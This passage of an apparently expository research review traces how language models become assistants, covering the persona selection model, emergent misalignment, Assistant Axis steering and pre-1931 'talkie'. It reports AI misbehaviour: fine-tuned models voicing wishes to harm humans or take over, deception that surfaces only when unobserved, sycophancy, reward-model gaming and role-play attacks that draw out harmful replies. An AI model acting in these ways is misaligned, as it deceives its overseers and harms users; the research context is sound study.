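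Richard Ngo objects in the same discussion that thin characters aren't unique to language models. A child may want to be polite before knowing what politeness involves, and work out the details later.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, say that they did not originate the idea. In February 2026 they gave it a name and collected the evidence for it. Their model makes two claims:

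1. In pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems.
2. Post-training refines one of these, which they call the Assistant, and users mainly interact with that persona.

The account also gives a rule for predicting the effects of training. If a training example pairs a request x with a reply y, training on it should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would write y in answer to x, even in situations that have nothing to do with x.

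Some of the evidence comes from behaviour. When a user asked why people crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and seemed to reason worse when it did. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly encourage displays of emotion, and panic did not help Gemini play, so they attribute both Claude's displays of emotion and Gemini's panic to the human characters in pretraining text. That is plausible for panic, but "our ancestors" could also come from fine-tuning, because people write example replies for it and might use the same words.

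In another test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and let the model continue. The model gave its goal as making paperclips, which is the goal of a well-known imaginary AI that takes over the world. This doesn't show that Claude had a secret goal, because the opening sentence already implied one. But nothing in post-training would plausibly reward an interest in paperclips, so the model must have taken the idea from stories about AI.

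Assistants also make mistakes that no person would. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was true. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to write a knowledgeable character and failing, just as an author who doesn't know better may have a character say something false. They may be right, but few transcripts could then count against their account, because human-like behaviour would support it and strange behaviour could be explained as a badly written character. Training experiments are a better test, because the rule implies something about how the model will behave after training.

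### Insecure code

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The models then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

According to the persona account, the model treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. To use invented figures, suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 999, and a malicious character is ten times as likely as a helpful one to slip a security hole into code that a user requested in good faith. Each example then multiplies the odds by ten, by the same rule that lets a few polite turns in a prompt single out a helpful writer. After three examples the odds are 1,000 to 999, or about even. Marks and colleagues think that treating fine-tuning as exactly this kind of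 calculation is somewhat too strong.

The calculation suggests a remedy. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, a helpful character is about as likely as a malicious one to supply it, so each example leaves the odds at about 1 to 999. Two groups of researchers tried this in 2025, calling it inoculation prompting. They kept the insecure code and changed only the requests, and the models no longer became broadly misaligned. This is good evidence for the persona account, because if bad code simply damaged the model, it should have done so whatever the request.

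Other results follow the same pattern. Models that learned to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. A person who uses those names is more likely to be living in the nineteenth century. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. The model had apparently learned about the character from descriptions, as it might learn about a historical figure.

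Wang and colleagues (2025) looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of emergent misalignment. They found a pattern of activity that was stronger in the misaligned versions and also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening the pattern increased the misbehaviour, and weakening it reduced it. The later training seems to have moved the model towards characters it had learned in pretraining.

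The persona idea was in print more than two years before anyone reported emergent misalignment, but Marks and colleagues applied it to the finding only afterwards, and they too call the result surprising. The explanation looks obvious only in hindsight. The idea predicts that training on insecure code will make the Assistant resemble someone who writes such code, but not what kind of person that will be. Careless or inexperienced programmers also write insecure code, and a model that took on their character would have become sloppy, not hostile.

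The account does lead to some predictions that developers could check beforehand. For example, when a company deploys a chatbot with confidential instructions, the developer could train the model to tell users either that it doesn't know what its instructions are or that it can't reveal them. Both replies keep the instructions secret, but the first is a lie, and Marks and colleagues predict that training the model to give it would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general.

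### What tuned models share with base models

If post-training mostly selects a persona, a tuned model should represent characters much the same way as its base model. Researchers often study this with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many patterns called features. A feature might respond to sarcasm or to Python code. Autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on its tuned version too. In a 2025 comparison by Minder and colleagues, fewer than 1 per cent of features were specific to the tuned model. Such features often concern refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions.

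Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be biased. Features that come from pretraining might be easier for people to interpret than ones that post-training creates. Researchers would then find mostly features from pretraining, even if post-training had created many new ones.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the Assistant with other characters a model can play. They had tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, take on 275 roles such as editor, jester and oracle. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under each of five role descriptions, for a total of 1,200 replies. The team discarded replies in which the model hadn't adopted the role, then averaged the network's activity over the rest to get a point for each role in a space with thousands of dimensions. They used replies without an assigned role to get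 a point for the default Assistant.

The roles differed most along one direction, with bards, ghosts and tricksters towards one end and analysts, reviewers and consultants towards the other. The roles lined up in nearly the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default Assistant was close to the end with the consultants. Lu and colleagues then defined

Assistant Axis = average activity as the default Assistant − average activity in the other roles

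To test what the axis does, they added or subtracted some of it from the network's activity while the model wrote, a technique called steering. When they told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that it was a language model developed in China, but when steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, models often wrote in a mystical or theatrical style.

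The team also took the axis from tuned versions of Gemma and Llama, added it to the corresponding base models, and had these continue openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". With steering towards the Assistant, the speakers were more often therapists and consultants, and less often people with a spiritual or religious purpose. They also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant mainly comes from helpful human characters in the base model, and that post-training later added associations such as being an AI.

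The first part of that conclusion has fairly direct support, since the direction already had a related effect before post-training. The second part is an inference from what the base models' speakers were like, because the team didn't follow the axis through training. The team also ran the tuned Gemma's role-played replies through the base model and found nearly identical main directions. This shows that the base model distinguishes the characters in text it is given, but not that it would have generated the same characters itself.

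### A loose hold on the role

Post-training holds a model only loosely in the Assistant's role. Lu and colleagues had other AI systems play users in long conversations with the three models. The models stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding or editing, but moved away from it when a user described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. The latest user message largely predicted where the next reply would fall on the axis.

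Movement away from the Assistant also made harmful replies more likely, though not for every character. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon was more willing to give harmful advice. The team reduced the problem by setting a minimum position on the axis:

new activity = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the network's activity at one layer, v is the axis scaled to length one, h·v is how far the activity lies along that axis, and τ is the minimum. If τ is 5 and h·v is 3, the formula adds 2v to bring h·v up to 5. If h·v is 7, it changes nothing. Applying this to several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful replies to role-play attacks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability and emotional understanding.

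The formatting of a conversation also affects which voice the model uses. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) asked eight pairs of base and tuned models, with up to 9 billion parameters, about themselves. Maczan counted how often they denied having feelings or abilities because they were only an AI, and how often they claimed experiences of their own. The tuned models answered both with and without the chat template, which consists of the labels and special tokens that mark each speaker's turn.

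| Model and format | Disclaims being more than an AI | Claims experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 12% | 5.5% |
| Tuned model, plain text | 36% | 15% |
| Tuned model, chat template | 53% | 1% |

Post-training therefore added 24 points to the disclaimer rate in plain text, and the template added another 17. As with other ingredients, these contributions depend on what else is present, and Maczan didn't test base models with the template. One tuned Gemma model generated a denial that it felt anything when the question came in the template, but generated text about "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me" without it. Maczan concludes that people shouldn't take such self-descriptions literally.

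In three of the tuned models, Maczan also found a direction that raised the disclaimer rate when added. Without the template, steering along this direction brought the rate to at least its level with the template. But the control experiment partly failed, because a random direction of the same size lowered the rate in Qwen by 25 points.

Such directions can also be hard to label, because the text on which a feature is active may not show how the feature affects the model's writing. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in a small Qwen model that was most active on disclaimers about being an AI. When they strengthened it, the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead of producing the expected increase in disclaimers, although only a minority of those replies were fully coherent.

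Even a simple trait of the Assistant can have more than one cause. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied three tuned models that answered science questions correctly until a user suggested a wrong answer. Certain attention heads in the earlier layers passed on the user's opinion before the model had reached an answer. In Llama, disabling a few of these heads removed most of the agreement and barely affected accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. The effect was more spread out in the other two models.

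The same heads were involved when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", a largely different set of heads suppressed the model's correct answer. To a user, both cases look like an assistant that is too eager to please. Thinking of it as an agreeable character may help us predict both, but it hides that fixing one need not fix the other.

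### Whether anything lies behind the persona

If the Assistant's traits accounted for everything the system does, making it safe would only require giving the Assistant good intentions. Marks and colleagues don't know whether those traits account for everything. At one extreme, some people picture the network as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and has aims of its own. At the other extreme is the view that the network is like an operating system, which runs the Assistant but has no aims.

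There are possibilities in between. Suppose a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to write as an Alice who lies, or it might learn to write as Alice in general and switch to Bob when those Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know what happened there, so neither character lies, but the system still misleads its users in a way that someone who studied only the characters' honesty would miss.

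The behaviour of tuned models outside the chat format gives some evidence against the idea of a monster with hidden aims. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the chat template. It continued with a quotation mark, some brackets and the formatting data of a programming notebook. GPT-3 had similarly treated the request for a frog story as part of a document. Claude received far more post-training than InstructGPT, but it still predicts documents when nothing marks the text as a conversation, and it showed no sign of hidden aims when it did so.

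Another experiment shows that post-training also affects how the model continues a user's message. The message says that a coin toss will decide the next task. Heads means working out a probability with two dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over 50 versions of the test, its base model typically gave heads and tails about equal chances.

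The user reports the toss, so the Assistant's preferences shouldn't affect the result. Someone who holds the monster view could say the network itself has acquired preferences, while someone who holds the operating system view could say the Assistant's traits have leaked into everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues think observations like these don't settle the matter but are evidence against the view that a tuned model is still purely a predictor of text.

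The answer could also change as reinforcement learning grows. Networks that started from random numbers have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without imitating human games, so a network can learn to pursue goals without getting them from a persona. Marks and colleagues expect more post-training to give models more opportunity to learn goals this way. They didn't notice the persona account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is an impression rather than a measurement.

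### How much post-training overrides

Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, agreed with most of nostalgebraist's essay but doubted that writing about dangerous AI does much to create it. He imagined a model with only two personas, one good and one bad. More discussion of misbehaving AI in the pretraining text might shift the odds between them by a couple of bits, or a factor of about four, while post-training shifts them far more. If post-training favoured the good persona by 20 bits, a factor of about a million, the final odds would be about 260,000 to 1 instead of a million to 1, a difference that would hardly matter.

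This works only if the two personas behave differently during training. A good assistant and one that behaves well only while it might be under test would write the same replies, so the 20 bits would not separate them and the factor of four from pretraining would remain. Hubinger's argument is therefore convincing for behaviour that trainers can see and reward, but much less so for motives that don't affect behaviour until later.

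Marks and colleagues cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who added descriptions of AI systems behaving badly or well to pretraining data and found corresponding differences in the assistants after post-training. This is some evidence that post-training doesn't completely override the effects of pretraining, though Hubinger expects developers to use even more post-training. In 2025, Marks replied to nostalgebraist that promoting a hopeful picture of AI wouldn't help much overall, but by February 2026 Marks and colleagues were recommending that developers add stories about admirable AI systems to the training data.

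## 2025 and 2026: rebuilding the step with ingredients removed

If an assistant's character comes partly from its pretraining text, that text might have to include particular things, such as transcripts of other chatbots, internet forums or modern conversation. OpenAI trained GPT-3 more than two years before ChatGPT came out, yet GPT-3 could play an assistant when prompted, and a little tuning turned it into InstructGPT. Transcripts of ChatGPT therefore can't be necessary. But GPT-3's web text did include forums, interviews and stories about talking computers, so testing whether those matter requires a model trained without them.

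### What recent base models have already read

A current base model is a poor subject for this test because it may already have been trained on conversations with assistants. People have posted chatbot conversations online since late 2022, and researchers have published large collections of them. *ShareChat* (2025) presents one such collection and cites others, including LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareLM. These collections show that web crawlers could find this kind of text, but not how much of it any particular model was trained on.

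Developers also add similar text on purpose. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a family of models whose training data and intermediate versions are all public. They trained the base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of selected text in a stage called midtraining, and finally on long documents. The midtraining text includes instruction data and examples of step-by-step reasoning to prepare the models for post-training. The result is still called a base model, which complicates any test of the superficial alignment hypothesis. If a thousand examples turn such a model into a good assistant, that doesn't show that a thousand would be enough for a model trained only on ordinary text.

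Outsiders can't check what most other models were trained on. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the leading open studies of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards start from models whose earlier training data is secret. If that data included the test problems, even rewards unrelated to correctness can appear to work as well as rewards for correct answers.

Scores for Olmo 2, the previous generation, show how much can change before post-training begins. *How2Everything* (2026) tested snapshots of these models on writing how-to procedures:

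| Point in training | Olmo 2, 1 billion parameters | Olmo 2, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of pretraining | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10% of pretraining | 0.76 | 4.74 |
| 40% of pretraining | 0.96 | 7.66 |
| End of pretraining | 1.59 | 10.43 |
| After midtraining | 6.39 | 22.29 |

At both sizes, midtraining raised the score by more than all of pretraining had. Midtraining usually uses higher-quality text as well as new kinds of text, so the instruction data may not account for the whole gain. The scores also don't show whether the models learned more about procedures or just became more likely to write one out properly.

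But midtraining doesn't produce a finished assistant. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compares Olmo 3 after each stage of post-training. It gives the base model three example answers in its prompt because base models tend to be unstable when they answer questions directly.

Some of the assistant's traits originate much earlier. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for directions in Olmo 3's network activity that correspond to four character traits, much as Lu and colleagues had looked for the Assistant Axis. The directions were present after 0.22 per cent of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens, long before midtraining, and could still be used to steer the finished chat models. Post-training changed how strongly the traits showed. Where it suppressed them, it did so mostly during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which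 trains a model directly on choices between replies.

### Taking out the talk about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove documents about AI and documents that describe other intelligent non-human beings negatively, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000. This removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text, which they replaced with more of the remaining documents.

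The filtered and unfiltered models then went through the same post-training, adapted from Olmo 3, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs of replies. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the filtered model scored 61 per cent and the unfiltered one 62. Over seven tests, the filtered model averaged 48 per cent and the unfiltered one 49.

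Removing the text about AI changed the base models' predictions of how an AI assistant would behave. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. On questions like this, the unfiltered base model chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time and the filtered one 31 per cent. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems to the unfiltered text lowered the figure to 9 per cent in a third model. After post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the third model still chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered model.

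So text about AI seems to affect what sort of assistant a model becomes much more than whether it can become one. But two million conversations can teach a model a great deal about being an assistant, and the filtered model might have needed more examples than the unfiltered one before it started acting like one. Tice and colleagues also had the resources for only one training run per version, so they can't say how much a one-point difference means.

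### A model that stops in 1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) left out far more in *Introducing talkie*. They trained talkie, a base model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They chose the date because works published by then are out of copyright in the United States. The novels, plays and newspapers of the time are full of conversation, so talkie can be used to test whether a model needs modern dialogue, but not whether it needs any dialogue.

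The team also trained a twin model with the same design and amount of computing on modern web text. The twin did better on standard tests on average. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap in knowledge. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy.

Errors in transcribing scanned pages probably account for some of the remaining gap. Software transcribed the old pages, and in one sample of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* it rendered "emerald green" as "e^merald ^reen". In the team's controlled experiments, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions achieved only 30 per cent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts with the same amount of computing. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. The training texts of talkie and its twin therefore differ in quality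 as well as date.

The team also tested whether models of this kind could write Python, a programming language created decades after their text ends. They put several example programs in the prompt and allowed 100 attempts at each problem. The models trained on old text did far worse than those trained on the web, but they solved a few problems and slowly improved as the team used more computing. All their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt included a function that shifts every letter five places forward in the alphabet, and talkie changed a plus sign to a minus to write the function that reverses the shift. So a model can learn a little of an unfamiliar format from its prompt even if nothing like it appeared in pretraining.

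### Etiquette manuals first, then Claude

To turn talkie into a dialogue agent, Levine and colleagues avoided ready-made collections of requests and replies. Those would have given it modern knowledge, a modern style and modern expectations of what an assistant should be like. They built their own training in three rounds:

1. They extracted requests and replies from old books with a regular structure, including etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, dictionaries and encyclopedias. They fine-tuned the base model on these pairs in a simple chat format.
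2. They generated new requests, such as to summarise a document, answer a question or continue a conversation. The model wrote replies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them, and DPO made the preferred replies more likely. On requests kept out of training, the judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.
3. They had Claude Opus 4.6 and talkie hold conversations of several turns, selected the better ones, and fine-tuned talkie on them to smooth out its remaining rough edges.

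The finished model responds to requests instead of continuing the text with more requests. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that, when asked whether another world war was coming, the model answered that this was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but warned of tensions in Europe. In *Introducing talkie*, Willison (2026) asked it for an SVG, a picture written as code, of a pelican riding a bicycle. It replied that somebody had generated such a picture in 1860 and described how the pelican sat on the saddle. The reply is useless as a drawing, but it does respond to the request, even though the model was trained on text written long before SVG existed.

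It also seems to do this without knowing what an AI assistant is. highload.tech's *Вінтажний чат-бот*, a Ukrainian news article, reports Duvenaud's remark that talkie doesn't know what a language model is. In Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, Duvenaud adds that it has no standing instructions and apparently can't work out when its own knowledge ends. Breen, in *Who does Talkie say it is?*, asked the model "Who are you?" while strengthening or weakening individual neurons. Some changes produced odd answers, such as a water-hen, but historical people and professions were normal answers even when no neurons were changed. The persona selection model would predict this, since the old text contains many characters who can answer questions but no chatbots.

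### What the modern world may have put back

Some modern text got into talkie's training data. In one reply, the model names Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and lists laws from the New Deal. It can also produce some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The team had trained a program to detect anachronistic phrases and remove the documents containing them, but it missed some documents. According to The Decoder, such text can get in when a 1960 edition of a 1925 book has a new preface, or when a library records the wrong date.

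The leak seems limited. Levine and colleagues measured how well talkie predicted nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Its predictions got worse for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. A few facts about the United Nations would also teach a model little about how to respond to a request.

The use of a modern judge is a more serious problem. The rating of 2.0 shows roughly what training on the old reference books achieved before preference training, and the rise to 3.4 depended on Claude's judgements. These also affected talkie's style, since an earlier version with 7 billion parameters wrote in listicles, the numbered lists typical of web articles, after this training. The same Claude model also graded the test, so part of the increase may come from talkie learning to get high scores from this judge, much as OpenAI's early summarisers learned to get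 high scores from their reward model.

In the second round, talkie wrote the replies and Claude only judged them. Claude's judgments could make some of talkie's replies more common, but they couldn't directly give the model new text to imitate. The third round did less to limit Claude's influence, because Claude's modern writing made up half of each conversation. The report includes no rating of the model after that round and no ratings by people, so it's hard to tell how much the conversations with Claude contributed.

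Putting talkie's twin through the same three rounds and comparing the two would show how much modern web text helps a model become a dialogue agent. However, talkie's Hugging Face project page lists base and chat versions of talkie but only a base version of the twin.

Other models trained on historical text don't provide the missing evidence. Willison notes that the makers of Mr. Chatterbox, a similar project, also used modern models to write conversations for its training. More attempts are likely, because small ones are cheap. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes building a base model with 340 million parameters and a cutoff of 1900 for about $80.

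Levine and colleagues hoped to release a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. They estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT. They also wanted to use their own historical models as judges instead of Claude. Breen's later experiment still used the 13-billion-parameter version, and no larger one seems to have come out by early December 2026.

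### Nothing but dialogue

Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) ran the reverse experiment in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, training a model with 135 million parameters only on transcripts of young children talking with their caregivers. The transcripts contained about 10 million words, split into three-turn extracts with speaker labels, and training went through them ten times. In one extract, the child says "all gone", the mother asks where the kitty is, and the child says "all gone" again.

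The team then tried to make the model a better conversation partner. For DPO, they used 18,000 pairs in which one reply was what the child had said and the other came from a different conversation. Separately, they tried reinforcement learning with four kinds of reward. Two compared the model's reply with one that a larger model had written in the role of a child, one by shared words and the other by similarity in meaning. The other two were a larger model's rating of the reply and the probability a larger model assigned to it.

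In all the tests below, the model chooses between two options, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The comparison model learned from more varied text.

| Test | After pretraining on dialogue | After DPO on real replies | After reinforcement learning (four rewards) | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's real reply or an unrelated one | 64.3% | 68.4% | 60.6–63.7% | 58.1% |
| Grammar, using words from child–caregiver talk | 65.5% | 64.8% | 62.5–65.2% | 77.7% |
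| Grammar, using a wider vocabulary | 56.1% | 55.6% | 55.1–56.4% | 72.2% |
| Real word or invented one | 40.3% | 40.5% | 39.7–40.8% | 57.2% |
| Basic knowledge of the world | 50.2% | 50.1% | 49.6–50.8% | 51.9% |

The dialogue model was better than the comparison model at recognising which reply belonged to a conversation. The team had excluded replies that repeated the caregiver's words, so the model wasn't just spotting repetition. But the dialogue model was much worse at grammar and couldn't reliably tell "sending" from the invented word "monding". DPO raised the score for choosing replies by about four points and barely changed the other scores, while reinforcement learning slightly lowered the reply score whichever reward the team used.

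The source of the replies mattered too. When the team ran DPO with replies that a larger model wrote while playing a child, the score for choosing real replies rose only from 64.3 to 64.9 per cent. Padovani and colleagues suggest that current models imitate the surface of children's speech much more easily than the way conversations between children and adults unfold.

In a first informal look, their model could continue a conversation plausibly, but it was far from a general assistant. Its vocabulary and grammar were limited, and its training text contained few of the things people ask assistants about. We can't tell from this experiment whether dialogue alone would be enough on a much larger scale, since talkie was trained on more than 10,000 times as much text and had almost 100 times as many parameters. The experiment also isn't a clean test of removing other kinds of text, because the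 comparison model differed in the kind of training it had as well.

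## 2021 to 2026: what was predicted in advance and what was not

Experiments such as talkie show which ingredients a dialogue agent doesn't need, but the people who run them already know that dialogue agents are possible. Forecasting is a harder test of whether a short list of ingredients explains the step from predictor to assistant. If it does, people who knew the ingredients early should have predicted some of what followed.

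So many people wrote about GPT-3 that some were almost certain to be right by chance. If 200 people each make an independent forecast with a 2 per cent chance of coming true, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^200, or 98 per cent. It is fairer to count both the correct and the incorrect predictions in a whole document.

### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen argued in 2020 that neural networks would keep gaining abilities as developers made them larger and gave them more data. Before GPT-3, Branwen had thought the gains were starting to level off, but its results led Branwen to expect that models with trillions of parameters would be possible and useful. Branwen was right about the general direction, but thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race and could not tell which abilities would appear at which size. The essay is an imperfect record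 of Branwen's views in 2020, because Branwen has kept editing it and it now links to a scenario published in 2025.

A follow-up from May 2022, Branwen's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, is easier to grade. It contains more than a dozen forecasts for the next two years, and Branwen later added verdicts to many of them. Branwen correctly predicted that InstructGPT's successors would keep improving and that having models reason in writing would bring further large gains. The most important miss, by Branwen's own account, was the forecast that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT came out six months after the follow-up. Branwen also expected models to keep learning while in use, but they still weren't doing so when Branwen graded the forecast. Branwen gave no verdict on the forecast that self-driving cars would make no major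 progress, although Waymo greatly expanded its driverless taxi service in those two years.

nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, was more doubtful. The essay dates from July 2021 and appeared unfinished that November, with a note that its author no longer fully endorsed all of it. nostalgebraist accepted that loss would keep falling and that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of human abilities. The doubt was whether feasible improvements in loss would make models noticeably smarter, since most of the important abilities might depend on the last tiny fraction of loss. Larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine language work but stay weak at abstract reasoning.

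Part of the essay holds up well. nostalgebraist complained that prompting badly underestimates what a model knows, and pointed out that BERT-Large, which is 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well on most tests after fine-tuning. InstructGPT soon confirmed that GPT-3 could do more than its default behaviour suggested. But the forecast about abstract reasoning was wrong, and anyone who had relied on it to prepare for 2026 would have been badly misled. In nostalgebraist's defence, the essay is about making predictors larger, and later models also had far more reinforcement learning.

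Ajeya Cotra came closer to describing what OpenAI would do next. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, from March 2021, Cotra suggested that GPT-3 might contain more knowledge about subjects such as illness than its answers showed, and proposed using human feedback to get the best advice it could give. OpenAI did much of this within a year with InstructGPT. But Cotra was proposing research, not forecasting a product, and OpenAI had already used the method on summaries. Cotra was also most interested in cases where the model has more knowledge than the people judging it, whereas InstructGPT improved greatly with ordinary judgements from about 40 contractors.

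Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, from August 2021, is a year-by-year story in which chatbots are fun but erratic in 2022, hype is enormous in 2023, and companies spend 2024 refining their models instead of training much bigger ones. A similar pause did happen. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each GPT model had been roughly 100 times larger than the last, but that GPT-5, released in 2025, used less computing for pretraining than GPT-4.5. Kokotajlo predicted useful assistants too late. In his story, the age of the AI assistant begins in 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT was released.

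### What OpenAI could calculate about GPT-4

OpenAI made more exact forecasts while it was training GPT-4. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a curve to the losses of much smaller models:

loss(C) = a × C^(−b) + c

Here C is the amount of computing used in training, and a, b and c are fitted numbers, with c being the loss that would remain however much computing a developer used. None of the small models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after training began, and GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code was very close to the curve.

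The team also predicted some scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing. It used a similar formula:

−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The pass rate is how often a model solves a given problem, and α and k are fitted numbers. Suppose a small model's typical pass rate is 10 per cent, which makes the left side 2.30, and suppose each tenfold increase in computing lowers the left side by a fifth. After three such increases, the left side is 1.18 and the typical pass rate is 31 per cent.

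The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the formula gives no forecast for a problem that no small model has ever solved. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the group OpenAI shows and nearly as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI could therefore forecast how much better GPT-4 would be at problems that small models sometimes solved.

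Extrapolating a trend can also give the wrong prediction. In the Hindsight Neglect test, a model has to judge whether somebody was right to take a bet, based on the odds and regardless of the outcome. Among earlier models, the larger ones did worse. GPT-4 reversed the trend and got almost everything right.

### Guessing without a trend

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, proposed two principles for predicting abilities that show no trend yet (*Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, 2023). The first is that if an ability would help a model lower its training loss, it will probably appear eventually, even if there is little sign of it now. The second is that complicated strategies tend to replace simple ones as models grow and learn from more and better data.

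How much an ability lowers the loss depends on how often it is useful:

fall in average loss = share of tokens where the ability helps × average saving on those tokens

Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on following a difficult proof, and following it lowers the loss on that token by 2. The average loss then falls by only 0.00002, so pretraining does little to encourage the skill. But if developers reward a model only for correct proofs, nearly all of its reward depends on being able to write them. Steinhardt's first principle therefore supports a much stronger prediction once developers reward checkable answers. The principle also applies to unwelcome abilities such as deception, one of the two examples Steinhardt discusses, because a model rewarded for human approval can gain by deceiving the people who judge it.

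The principles are more useful for listing possibilities than for predicting when any of them will arrive. The list is very long, because almost every human skill would help predict some text. It can also be incomplete. No one could have predicted from either principle that training a model on insecure code would make it hostile in unrelated conversations.

### Langford's doubts and the proofs of 2026

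In *An AI Miracle Malcontent*, Langford wrote that he didn't trust GPT-4 with mathematics and often found its reasoning shaky. This was a fair description of GPT-4 but a poor guide to its successors. Professional forecasters had also underestimated progress in mathematics. In 2021, those commissioned by Steinhardt expected the best model to solve about 13 per cent of a set of competition problems by the middle of 2022, but it solved 50 per cent.

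By then Branwen had named mathematics as a possible surprise. The May 2022 forecasts included at least one unexpected breakthrough. That prediction was almost certain to come true, but Branwen also gave specific reasons why automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden change. Models could write code and reason in words, they had been trained on a great deal of mathematics, and computing power was growing.

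OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when, it reports, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results. In September 2026, about 10,000 of its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Credit for the method is disputed. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991.

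These proofs count heavily against *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a sceptical essay from the GPT-3 period. The essay argued that transformers mostly interpolate, meaning that they fill in the gaps between examples they have seen. A network trained on points from the curve y = x², for instance, can fit those points closely without discovering the rule, and then go wrong outside their range. GPT-3 scored 35 per cent on conceptual physics questions where guessing would give 25, and the essay expressed doubt that a later GPT could work out the laws of the pendulum from reading about pendulums. It is hard to describe the proof of a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades as interpolation, unless the term is stretched until it rules nothing out. The essay also suggested that a completely different design would soon overtake transformers, but the leading models with published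 designs in 2025 were still transformers.

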